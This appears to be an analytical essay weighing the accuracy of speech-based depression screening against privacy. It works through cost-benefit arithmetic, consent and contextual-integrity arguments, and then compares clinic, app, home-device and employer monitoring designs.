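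Longer recordings improve depression screening only up to a point. *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2025) tested two systems that scored the words people used when answering questions about topics such as work and home life. Both did badly with fewer than 30 to 50 words, or about 20 seconds of speech. The better one stopped improving at about 1,000 words, or just over eight minutes. These are older models, and the better one made more use of extra words, so a current model might keep improving beyond eight minutes. Asking a new question also helped more than letting someone continue a long answer, but passive software can't ask questions.

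*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* shows how much accuracy a clinic could lose by collecting less speech. A language model reached an AUC of 0.675 from roughly the first 100 words a patient said, 0.736 from all the patient's words and 0.774 from both sides of the conversation. The first 100 words provided about three quarters of the improvement over chance that all the patient's words did. A clinic that stopped recording there would lose some accuracy, but it wouldn't have a recording of private matters the patient discussed later, such as her marriage.

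Analyzing words as well as sound may predict depression better, but it intrudes more on privacy, because words are what people most want to keep private. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports that sound alone predicted depression less well than text did, and that combining them with other information worked best.

Personal baselines offer the worst trade-off between accuracy and privacy so far. The operator has to keep months of measurements and be able to identify each speaker, which is a certain loss of privacy for a doubtful gain in accuracy. Yeh and colleagues compared the earliest and latest recordings of 178 World Trade Center responders and found no clear link between changes in their voices and changes in their PTSD symptoms, though they could have missed a weak one.

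### Where fewer errors cost little privacy

Of the available improvements, adding a confirming questionnaire has the smallest drawbacks. In the example of 10,000 people, giving the PHQ-9 to everyone the software flags removes about two thirds of the false alarms and loses few true cases. The clinic learns nine more things about each flagged person, but that person can see the questions and decide whether to answer.

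Hiding the speaker's identity may even make depression detection more accurate. In *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023) trained a model to ignore who was speaking. This halved its accuracy at identifying speakers, and its F1 score for depression was 3.7% higher than the best earlier result from audio alone.

Hiding other traits can make depression harder to detect. In *InfoShield*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove signs of gender and age from recordings of 118 Italian speakers. A program guessed gender correctly 92.6% of the time from the original recordings but only 55.5% from the protected versions. The F1 score for depression fell from 0.834 to 0.784. Scores varied by about 0.1 between rounds of testing, so the real loss could be zero or considerably larger. Adding random noise during training,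 a blunter method, reduced the score to 0.707 at a weak setting and 0.568 at a strong one.

In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a competition to disguise voices, no single system was best at hiding the speaker, preserving the words and preserving emotion. But an operator may not need all three. Cui and colleagues found that disguising voices interfered most with detecting voice disorders, which depends on fine details of sound. It generally interfered less with mental health tasks.

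Processing speech on the device protects people from a data breach at the company, but it makes errors harder to find. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, point out that it determines only where the computation happens, not what the device keeps, who else in the house can see it or what the next update will change. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model built into devices, reports that users got no visible cue when the model failed and warns that updates may change its behaviour.

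The supplier of a depression app might not notice if an update doubled the number of people flagged. The supplier could reduce this risk by testing every new version on the same set of volunteers' recordings, and by letting users send in flagged clips for someone to check. Both methods expose only people who have agreed to share their recordings.

### Adding a cost for everyone monitored

The earlier net-benefit calculation counted cases found and false alarms, but gave no weight to the privacy of the thousands of people whom the software never flags. Let *C* be what monitoring costs each person, flagged or not. As before, *B* is the benefit of a true flag and *H* is the harm of a false one. Then

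net benefit = cases found − (false alarms × *H* / *B*) − (people monitored × *C* / *B*)

Suppose one true flag is worth nine false ones, so *H* / *B* is 1/9. On the more pessimistic estimate of its accuracy, speech software used alone finds 517 cases among the 10,000 people and raises 3,056 false alarms. Monitoring does more good than harm if

517 − (3,056 / 9) − (10,000 × *C* / *B*) > 0

The false alarms cancel out the benefit of about 340 cases, which leaves 177. Dividing by 10,000 gives

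*C* / *B* < 177 / 10,000, or about 1/56

The same calculation can be done for a single case. The clinic monitors about 19 people for each case it finds, so if false alarms did no harm, monitoring could harm each person by up to 1/19 of the benefit of a true flag and still break even. But each case also comes with about six false alarms, and their harm offsets two thirds of that benefit. Dividing the remaining third among 19 people lowers the limit to about 1/56 of the benefit per person.

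*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a way to estimate such a burden, which it calls "test harm". A clinic asks how many people it would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 100, the burden per person is 1/100 of the benefit of finding one case, and speech monitoring passes, but it fails if the answer is 30.

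A fifty-sixth of a true flag is easier to picture as a number of people monitored per recovery. In the earlier illustration, 100 true flags led to two or three extra recoveries. If recoveries are the only benefit, the clinic would have to monitor about 1,900 to 2,800 people for each extra recovery, after allowing for false alarms. It would have to believe that one recovery outweighs the privacy all those people lose.

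The limit depends on the design and on how often the software and the questionnaire make the same errors.

| Design | Net benefit before the cost per person | Highest acceptable cost per person, as a share of *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone, errors follow the PHQ-9 | 177 | 1/56 |
| Speech alone, unrelated errors | 474 | 1/21 |
| Speech then PHQ-9, errors follow the PHQ-9 | 376 | 1/27 |
| Speech then PHQ-9, unrelated errors | 537 | 1/19 |
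| PHQ-9 for everyone | 527 | 1/19 |

Adding a questionnaire therefore doubles the loss of privacy that a clinic could justify on the pessimistic estimate. But passing this test only shows that monitoring is better than doing nothing. If everyone would answer a PHQ-9, the software does better than the questionnaire only when the errors are unrelated, and then by a benefit equivalent to ten cases per 10,000 people. Monitoring would then be worth choosing only if it bothered people about as little as filling in a form does. The case for it is stronger among people who don't fill in forms.

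The prevalence of depression also matters. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* subtracts each test's cost and harm in a similar way, which gives a probability of disease below which nobody should run the test. For speech alone, on the pessimistic estimate, that threshold is a prevalence of 5.4% if monitoring itself does no harm, and 6.9% if it harms each person by a hundredth of *B*. Prevalence in a young, healthy workforce might well be below the threshold.

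### Whether privacy belongs in a sum

The calculation assumes that a clinic may add up small losses of privacy and set them against a large benefit to someone else. The cost-benefit view defends this as follows:

1. A monitoring programme is good or bad only because of its effects on people's lives.
2. Losing privacy is one of those effects, and people can compare it with others, such as months of depression.
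3. A clinic should choose the option with the best overall effects, whoever gains or loses.

On this view, the clinic should monitor if the harm per person is small enough and no alternative does better. But this seems to favour secrecy, because if the harm is the discomfort people feel, a clinic can reduce it to almost nothing by not telling them they are being monitored.

A defender can reply that people can lose something without noticing, as a woman does when her husband secretly reads her diary. That is fair, but it means that surveys of how people feel can't establish the size of the loss. Somebody has to choose a figure, and a clinic that wants the software can choose one below 1/56.

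A second view starts from consent and rights:

1. Adults are entitled to decide who examines their state of mind.
2. Outside an emergency, a benefit to other people doesn't cancel that entitlement.
3. Monitoring people who haven't validly agreed overrides it.

A clinic therefore may not monitor those people, even if the benefits outweigh the harms. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights "side constraints" because they limit how anyone may pursue a goal, rather than being weighed along with other considerations.

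Tom is the hardest case for this view, because someone who thinks he is just tired may well refuse monitoring that could help him. Respecting his refusal puts his right to decide ahead of his health. But a nurse can still ask Tom how he is, and a flag from the software would raise the probability that he is depressed to only about 14%, which is far from an emergency. If he said on a call that he planned to kill himself that night, that would be an emergency. Taking consent seriously means accepting that some people will still go without help because they refused.

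Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is more concerned with where information goes:

1. Each social setting has norms about who may share what information, with whom and on what terms.
2. Information that follows those norms doesn't breach anyone's privacy, even if many people know it.
3. Information that leaves the setting, or otherwise breaks its norms, does breach privacy, unless the new arrangement serves the setting's purposes and wider values better than the old one.

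Ruth's doctor may therefore learn that she is sleeping badly but may not tell her manager. Scoring her billing call for depression also breaks the norms, even if the health plan never shares the score.

The most serious objection is that norms follow habits, so if companies got everyone used to devices that always listen, the breach would seem to disappear. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms are presumed right only until there is good reason to reject them. A widespread practice can still be wrong if it is unfair or defeats the purpose of the setting, as monitoring would if it made patients afraid to talk to their doctors. This answer works well for medicine, where people largely agree on the purpose, but less well for offices, where employers and staff may disagree about what an employer is entitled to know.

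Each view is most useful for a different decision. Consent should determine whom an operator may monitor, and contextual integrity should determine who may receive the result. The sum can then rule out designs that aren't worth running even with willing participants. Consent also makes the sum more favourable, because the people who would mind most can refuse.

The views still conflict over whether to turn monitoring on by default. Doing so would reach more people, which might increase the net benefit, but it would include people who never really agreed. Because the net benefit is so small, reaching more people is a poor reason to stop asking for consent.

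### Comparing the designs

| Design | Main gain | Main harm | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in clinic call, then a PHQ-9 | Finds some depressed people who ignore questionnaires sent to them | Staff may assume that unflagged patients are well | Depressed patients whom the software misses |
| Phone app that tells only its user | Might warn someone of a relapse between appointments | Repeated false alarms that nobody checks | The user |
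| Always-on home device that alerts others | Might get help to someone who lives alone | Constant exposure of private life | Everyone in the home, including visitors |
| Employer or school monitoring | Reaches people who never see a doctor | Lost jobs, punishment and guarded speech | Staff and students, who can't easily refuse |

**An opt-in clinic call followed by a PHQ-9** is the easiest to defend. The patient has agreed, the result stays with people who already handle health information, and the clinic can stop recording after a few minutes. The slides on benefits and risks in *Using Speech to Detect Mental Health Symptoms* (Low, 2023) list, as a low risk, sending a follow-up assessment to someone flagged by mistake. If 80% of patients agreed, and depressed patients agreed as often as others, the clinic would find about 388 cases per 10,000 patients instead of 485.

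The clinic should drop the software if most of its patients reply to a questionnaire sent by text message. Evidence that the software detects depression in people with low PHQ-9 scores would strengthen the case for using it. But the clinic would then have to change the second step, because Tom scores 4 on the PHQ-9 and that step would clear him. A nurse would need to talk to him.

**A phone app that tells only its user** gives that person the most control. An adult who understands its limits should be free to try it, but there is little reason to expect it to help. Automatic messages made no difference to people's symptoms in the German trial of online screening, and false alarms add up when an app tests people every week.

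There is also no good evidence that such an app would detect a relapse. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that estimates severity from people's conversations with an AI mental health tool. Its AUC was above 0.80 at every cutoff, but it correctly identified only 40% of cases in the severe range because it pushed its estimates towards the middle of the scale. The paper says the model still needs to be tested on changes within the same person before anyone uses it for alerts. Everyday phone calls would probably be harder to score than conversations about mental health.

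The user's consent doesn't cover the people they talk to. Apple has added features to its watch that can show a transcript of the last 15 seconds of conversation or summarise a longer one. The wearer has to turn them on, but other people may not know about them. Dellinger (2026), in *State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch*, reports that the New Hampshire attorney general's office is reviewing the features. The features don't screen for depression, but an app that did would have the same consent problem unless it could capture only the user's voice.

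The app would be worth recommending if a trial showed it caught relapses that a weekly two-question text message missed. It should also offer users a PHQ-9 after flagging them, and a way to reach a clinician.

**An always-on home device that alerts others** is hard to justify for depression alone. The closest existing product, made by Sensi, is for older people. Its audio devices plug into the wall in the bathroom, bedroom and living room, detect "physical, emotional, and cognitive issues" and alert care agencies. The company says it captures only care-related events, but the devices have to process other sounds to identify those events.

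Longreads (2026) summarises an article by Steven Blum, who uses Sensi to monitor his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. Blum writes that Sensi records coughs, toilet flushes and "even snippets of private conversations", and asks whether someone of that age can fully understand what they are agreeing to. His father called it "pretty weird" but "worth it", according to The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home*.

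The father's answer deserves respect, but he was accepting a device that might help him stay in his own home, which a depression score wouldn't do. Someone who has agreed to fall detection should get a separate choice about mood monitoring, even if the same microphone can do both.

The calculation is also less favourable at home, because people lose privacy every day but new episodes of depression are rare. If the device picks up two other people for every person it monitors, and each loses as much privacy as that person, the limit falls from 1/56 to about 1/169. Some of those people may be paid carers, who would then be under surveillance at work.

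Monitoring can do more harm depending on who gets the alerts. Flock Safety, a surveillance company, tested street microphones that listened for human distress, then withdrew the feature in July 2026. Critics had warned that it could bring armed police to someone's location, as Techdirt reported. A home device would be easier to accept if the resident chose the only person it alerted, the rooms it monitored and the times it ran, and if a trial had shown that its alerts led to better care. A regular phone call from that person might do as much good.

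**Employer or school monitoring** fails on all three views. Staff and students can't freely refuse, the information leaves health care, and guarded speech makes the software less accurate. According to Low, the high or unacceptable risks include assessing people without their consent and rejecting someone for a job or insurance.

Better accuracy wouldn't change the verdict on monitoring by employers, because it would help them avoid hiring people with depression. A voluntary service run by an outside clinic that gave the employer no individual results could change it, but that would be much the same as the clinic call. An employer worried about the mood of its call centre staff could start with an anonymous survey about shifts and workload. Nagy draws on Ann Cvetkovich's description of depression as a "public feeling", which has causes in how people live as well as in individual patients.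 A survey could reveal some of those causes without identifying anyone.

Schools have a stronger argument, because a child can die if a suicide risk is missed. But that argument supports responding to alarming things a student writes or says, which a counsellor can read or hear and judge. A flat voice in a classroom gives the counsellor much less evidence. Monitoring speech for depression would need a trial showing that it got students help they wouldn't otherwise have had, and a binding rule against using flags for discipline. Until then, a school would do better to spend the software money on a counsellor.
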